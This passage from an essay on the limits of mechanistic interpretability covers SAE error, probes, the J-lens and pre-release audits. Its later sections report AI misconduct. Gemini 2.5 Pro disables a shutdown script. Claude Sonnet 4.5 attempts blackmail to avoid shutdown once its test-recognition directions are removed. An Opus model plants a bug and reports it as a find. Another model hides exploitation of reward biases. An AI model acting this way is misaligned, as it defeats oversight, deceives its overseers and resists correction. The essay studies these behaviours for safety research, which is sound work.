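In the same paper, Cheng argues that AI systems couldn't do the explaining either. Cheng takes Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within, so a model can't fully explain itself, and a larger model used to explain it would also need explaining. But Gödel's theorem limits what formal systems can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from printing a complete description of itself, and programmers have written programs that do this. People also don't need to understand the system that finds an explanation if they can check the explanation, just as they can check a proof without knowing how its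 author thought of it.

Unlike the theorems, Cheng's thesis could be refuted by one full, readable account of an ability that nobody could program before neural networks. Researchers don't have one yet. Their most complete explanations are of addition modulo 113, finding the largest of four numbers and closing quotation marks, all of which a programmer could have written code for decades ago. This is consistent with Cheng's view, but we would also see it if researchers had started with the easiest cases.

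The argument is about which abilities can be explained, so it doesn't imply that any particular share of variance or loss will remain unexplained.

### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the opposite view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behavior of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids to do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare people to computers, any of which can in principle imitate any other given enough time and memory.

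The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. A network uses these concepts in its computation, but no amount of teaching or translation could make them clear to a person. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, since people often learn unfamiliar concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they don't argue for the truth of the principle. They also don't define which systems it covers or what "most" means, though they suggest explained variance as one possible measure. That measure would need care, since an SAE can explain much of the variance with latents that nobody understands. They think that if the weak form is false, researchers in the field should consider working on something else.

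*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives an older reason for hope. It concedes that training doesn't favor structures that people can read, but points out that natural selection doesn't either, and biologists have still made sense of a great deal of anatomy and chemistry. On this view, people can fully reverse-engineer networks with effort comparable to what it takes to understand living things. The comparison makes success plausible, but biologists haven't fully explained any animal.

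Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow earlier philosophical work in connecting understanding with compression. On this view, we understand a series of observations when we have something shorter from which we could reproduce them, so purely random observations can't be understood. They add that compression alone is not enough, since compressing a document into a zip file doesn't make it any clearer.

The link between compression and understanding can also fail in the other direction, because some things that can't be compressed are easy to understand. A phone book with a thousand names and random seven-digit numbers is an example. Nobody can compress the numbers, but anyone can look up the number for a name. By the compression standard the list is incomprehensible, although the only hard thing about it is its length. The lookup in Nanda and colleagues' study of factual recall is similar. We can state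 exactly which sport the model gives for each athlete, even though the team could not break the lookup into meaningful steps.

If much of a network is like the phone book, that part is incompressible but contains no alien concepts, and the difficulty is the time it takes to read. At ten seconds per entry, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to read ten million entries and about 1,800 years to read 1.3 billion, the invented number of features used earlier to illustrate a heavy tail. To explain a single answer, though, researchers need to read only the entries that the network used, which might be a few hundred per token.

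The phone book example shows that proving a network incompressible wouldn't prove that people can't understand it. The example doesn't establish that people can understand networks, because a network could also be a huge table whose entries are unreadable, or whose entries interact in ways that nobody sees by reading them separately.

### From a remainder to irreducibility

Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part of an SAE's error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. This establishes that this kind of dictionary, with that number of active latents, stops improving, but not that the network is irreducible.

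The remainder can stay flat as an explanation grows even when the network has a short, complete description. As an extreme example, suppose a network outputs 1 if an odd number of 20 particular switches are on, and the switches are set at random. That rule describes the network completely, but an explanation that uses 19 or fewer of the switches predicts the output no better than a coin flip. The remainder therefore stays at 100% as the explanation grows to include more switches, and drops to zero only when it includes the twentieth.

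Real networks probably contain few such all-or-nothing computations, but the example shows why a remainder needs to pass further tests before it counts as evidence about the network. It should persist across methods that make different assumptions, and it should persist as the whole explanation gets longer, not just one part of it. It should also affect the network's behavior, since otherwise it could be noise.

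The evidence is strongest that the remainder affects behavior. Restoring the nonlinear error improved the models' predictions in Engels and colleagues' tests, and Marks and colleagues' circuits largely stopped working without the residual stream's error nodes. These results measure average performance on text or on a few tasks, so they don't show that every part of the remainder matters.

The evidence on explanation length is mixed. Larger dictionaries did little to reduce the nonlinear error in the middle layers, but using more active latents reduced both that error and the constant part of the error in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4. So the remainder shrinks, though slowly, as the explanation of each token gets longer. Researchers haven't found a length at which it stops shrinking, and plots of explained share against length end where explanations become too long to read.

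The weakest part of the case for irreducibility is that the remainder persists across methods. SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all leave something out, but these failures aren't independent evidence, because all three methods assume that a network processes each token with a small number of simple parts, either directions in the activations or small pieces of the weights. They would all miss activity spread thinly over hundreds of directions. Methods that drop this assumption have had little testing. Claflin added products of latents, which reduced the error by roughly 1%, but only tested this on one layer of one small model.

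Comparing where existing methods fail could give better evidence. Suppose two methods each leave 20% of a model's behavior unexplained. If their failures are unrelated, only 4% is unexplained by both, and combining the methods would explain most of what each leaves out. If both fail on the same 20%, that would suggest the cause is a property of the network or an assumption the methods share. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones, but this only compares SAEs with each other. Nobody seems to have checked whether parameter decomposition also does badly on those tokens.

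The remainder also depends on the choice of measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from a 2025 essay by Dmitry Vaintrob, that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and they extend it to the choice of metric. A remainder that persists at one scale can disappear at another. For example, the 12 nodes of the sparse model's circuit explain almost everything about whether the model will close a quotation with the right mark, but almost nothing about the exact probability of every token.

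A remainder that passed all these tests would still not prove that the network is incompressible. It would show that several kinds of explanation fail, but someone could always propose another, and no general procedure can certify that a long description has no shorter equivalent. A successful explanation, however, does prove that a particular network is compressible. For example, the weights of the transformer that adds modulo 113 looked arbitrary until Nanda and his colleagues found that it uses cosines to do the addition.

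## Could something important lie in the unexplained part?

People have to decide how far to trust particular models long before anyone settles whether networks are irreducible. Some want to know why a model gave a certain answer, and others want to know whether it would ever do something harmful, such as hide a security flaw in code it writes. The unexplained part is a much bigger problem for the second question than for the first.

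### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A partial explanation can show that a mechanism is present. In the Dallas example, swapping Texas latents for California ones showed that Claude's answer depends on a representation of the state. The error nodes might contain another route to the same answer, but the first route would still exist.

To show that a mechanism is absent, researchers need a search that would have found it. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden objective, and let $d$ be the chance that the search finds such an objective if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing,

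$$P(\text{hidden objective} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

If $p$ is 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 1.1% when $d$ is 90%, but only to 7.7% when $d$ is 25%. Nobody knows $d$ for a real model. The share of variance an SAE explains can't be used as $d$, because an objective might take up very little variance and fall entirely into the error. The objective might also lie in the explained part under a misleading label.

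Explanations of single answers also often imply that something is absent from the network. For example, "The model refused because it recognized a test" implies that it would otherwise have complied, so nothing else in the network was enough to make it refuse.

Researchers can also be wrong about what they have found, if they mislabel it. Ma and colleagues, who proved that sparse methods miss dense activity, also tested latents that seem to represent reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For each of the others, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent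 met the paper's criteria for a reasoning feature. The criteria were strict, but a researcher who stopped after the first comparison could have mistaken a latent that detects words like "wait" for a reasoning mechanism.

### One request in a million

An average score can hide failures on a few tokens, and the harmful behaviors people worry about may be extremely rare. Suppose a model hides a security flaw in its code on one request in a million. Each request and its answer total 1,000 tokens, and the flaw takes up 20 of them. If an explanation misses this behavior completely, adding 10 to the loss on each of those 20 tokens, the average loss over all billion tokens rises by 0.0000002.

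An explanation that recovers 99% of the loss, with a normal loss of 2 and a baseline of 12, raises the average loss by 0.1. That is 500,000 times as much as the missed behavior adds, so an explanation could have half a million omissions of this size and still score 99%. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, it hides a flaw in about 100 of them.

Random testing is also unlikely to catch the behavior. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is

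$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

If a behavior occurs in one in a million requests, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of including it, and it takes about 3 million requests to reach 95%. With 300 texts, the number Engels and colleagues used to study SAE errors, the chance would be 0.03%.

Someone who already has the bad answer is in a better position because they can trace that one case. The average score then matters less than the size of the error on that input. But dictionaries may handle rare inputs worst, as the scrambled request for password-stealing software suggests.

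### SAEs against simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs drop anything that matters for safety, using the practical task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results.

They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The hardest test used other datasets, with kinds of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful that were not in the training prompts.

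The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used only one latent could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 latents, it did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected a few interpretable latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought these would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

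They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chats. The 0.048 drop leaves an AUROC of about 0.95, which means the probe ranks a harmful prompt below a harmless one about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the probe on the original activations.

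Smith and colleagues infer that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. That is the most likely explanation, though the reconstruction might contain the information in a form that a probe trained on familiar prompts doesn't detect. Either way, someone who tested only the familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE loses almost nothing.

The researchers offer several possible reasons for the latents' poor performance. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them badly. Accidental patterns can also have their own latents, so a detector that uses few latents may still rely on them. The researchers could not determine which of these explanations was right and suspect a mixture.

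SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Other studies mostly agree. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the results of SAEs with simple methods, even at finding flaws in datasets, though they don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. Smith and colleagues cite an exception, a study by Bricken and colleagues on biology-related misuse, in which SAEs had a slight advantage.

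This kind of comparison favors the probe, which is trained on labeled examples of what it should detect. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels and can't reconstruct more than the activation contains. But a probe can only find what somebody has thought to label, so it wouldn't reveal a danger that nobody had imagined. It also doesn't explain anything about how the network works.

Even an excellent probe does little to show that a model is free of rare problems. If one prompt in a million is harmful, and a probe catches it but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, a reviewer would have to look through about 1,000 false alarms to find it.

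### Judging explanations by their uses

After these results, and similar ones from other groups, the Google DeepMind team cut back its basic research on SAEs. Later in 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Nobody could say what a lower but still nonzero reconstruction error meant, or how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team also wrote that the error "shows no signs of going away".

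It now recommends judging interpretability research by whether the research helps with an objective task that stands in for a real goal. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, as blinded teams did in a study by Marks and colleagues. These exercises also give an estimate of $d$, the chance that a search finds a hidden goal, at least for goals that resemble the planted ones.

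The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve a model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through math problems. From the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence about why the model resisted in this setting, and the researchers didn't need to explain any of its activations to get it.

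The team doesn't call full reverse-engineering useless and can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. But Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sees no realistic way to get the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability, according to a quotation in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

People who still aim for deep understanding have objected. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller steps, and that many people think they can substantially reduce the risks from AI. A third, who had doubted this branch of interpretability for years, said the outcome was foreseeable.

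*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that use fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it produced any understanding.

This objection matters most for claims that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Researchers can score a method on planted goals because they know the answer, but they have no known answer to check such a claim against in a real model. A method might therefore make progress toward ruling out dangerous mechanisms without scoring any better. Reconstruction scores don't measure that progress either, as the example of the security flaw shows.

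### When a tenth of the activity was enough

Researchers have sometimes learned what they wanted to know from a small part of a network's activity. The strongest example is from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which found that in Anthropic's Claude models, a small component of a concept's vector largely determines which concept the model names.

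The study's method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each word in the vocabulary. The J-lens measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same and later tokens, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per token, representing a tendency to produce that token now or later. An activation's J-space component is the part that a short sum of these directions can reproduce. About 25 directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

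Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became "6". They ran a similar test on 90 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. Swapping only the J-space component of that step's representation changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the representation, which had most of the variance, changed it as expected in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.

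For such a question, explaining only the J-space could be enough, even though this leaves at least 90% of the variance unexplained.

But what counts as enough depends on the task. In another experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. A researcher who read only the J-space would misunderstand how the model writes Spanish. In its public summary, Anthropic acknowledges that the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does.

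### Audits before release

Developers have begun to use such partial explanations when testing models before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations that they associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the vector by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team cites the case as proof that partial understanding can be enough.

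Gurnee and colleagues examined one such test, in which Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the words with the strongest J-lens readings included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words related to testing, the model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

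This is evidence that recognizing the test was one cause of the good behavior. There were other causes too, since the model still declined to blackmail in more than 90% of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds. The original result of no blackmail attempts in 180 runs was also weak evidence that the model would never attempt it. Even if the runs were independent, a model that attempts blackmail once in every 60 runs on average would make no attempts in 180 runs about 5% of the time.

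The lens can also help explain puzzling behavior described in a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. While it was reading the results, the strongest J-lens words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it.

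They also examined transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. In the lens's output, "panic" was among the top words at the point where the model's plan changed, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception. The bad behavior was already visible in the transcript, so the lens gave evidence about intent but wasn't needed to find the problem.

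A harder test is whether the lens reveals an objective on prompts where the model behaves normally. One model had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide this. On ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings in the middle layers, but never for a comparison model without that training. The researchers knew what the training had implanted and which words to look for, so the result doesn't show how often an auditor without that knowledge would have noticed the objective.

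According to the study, the lens can only name concepts that have single-token names, some of its readings make no sense to people, and it finds little in the first third of a model's layers. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. They don't claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through it, and they warn that a sufficiently practiced bad behavior might bypass it, as fluent Spanish does.
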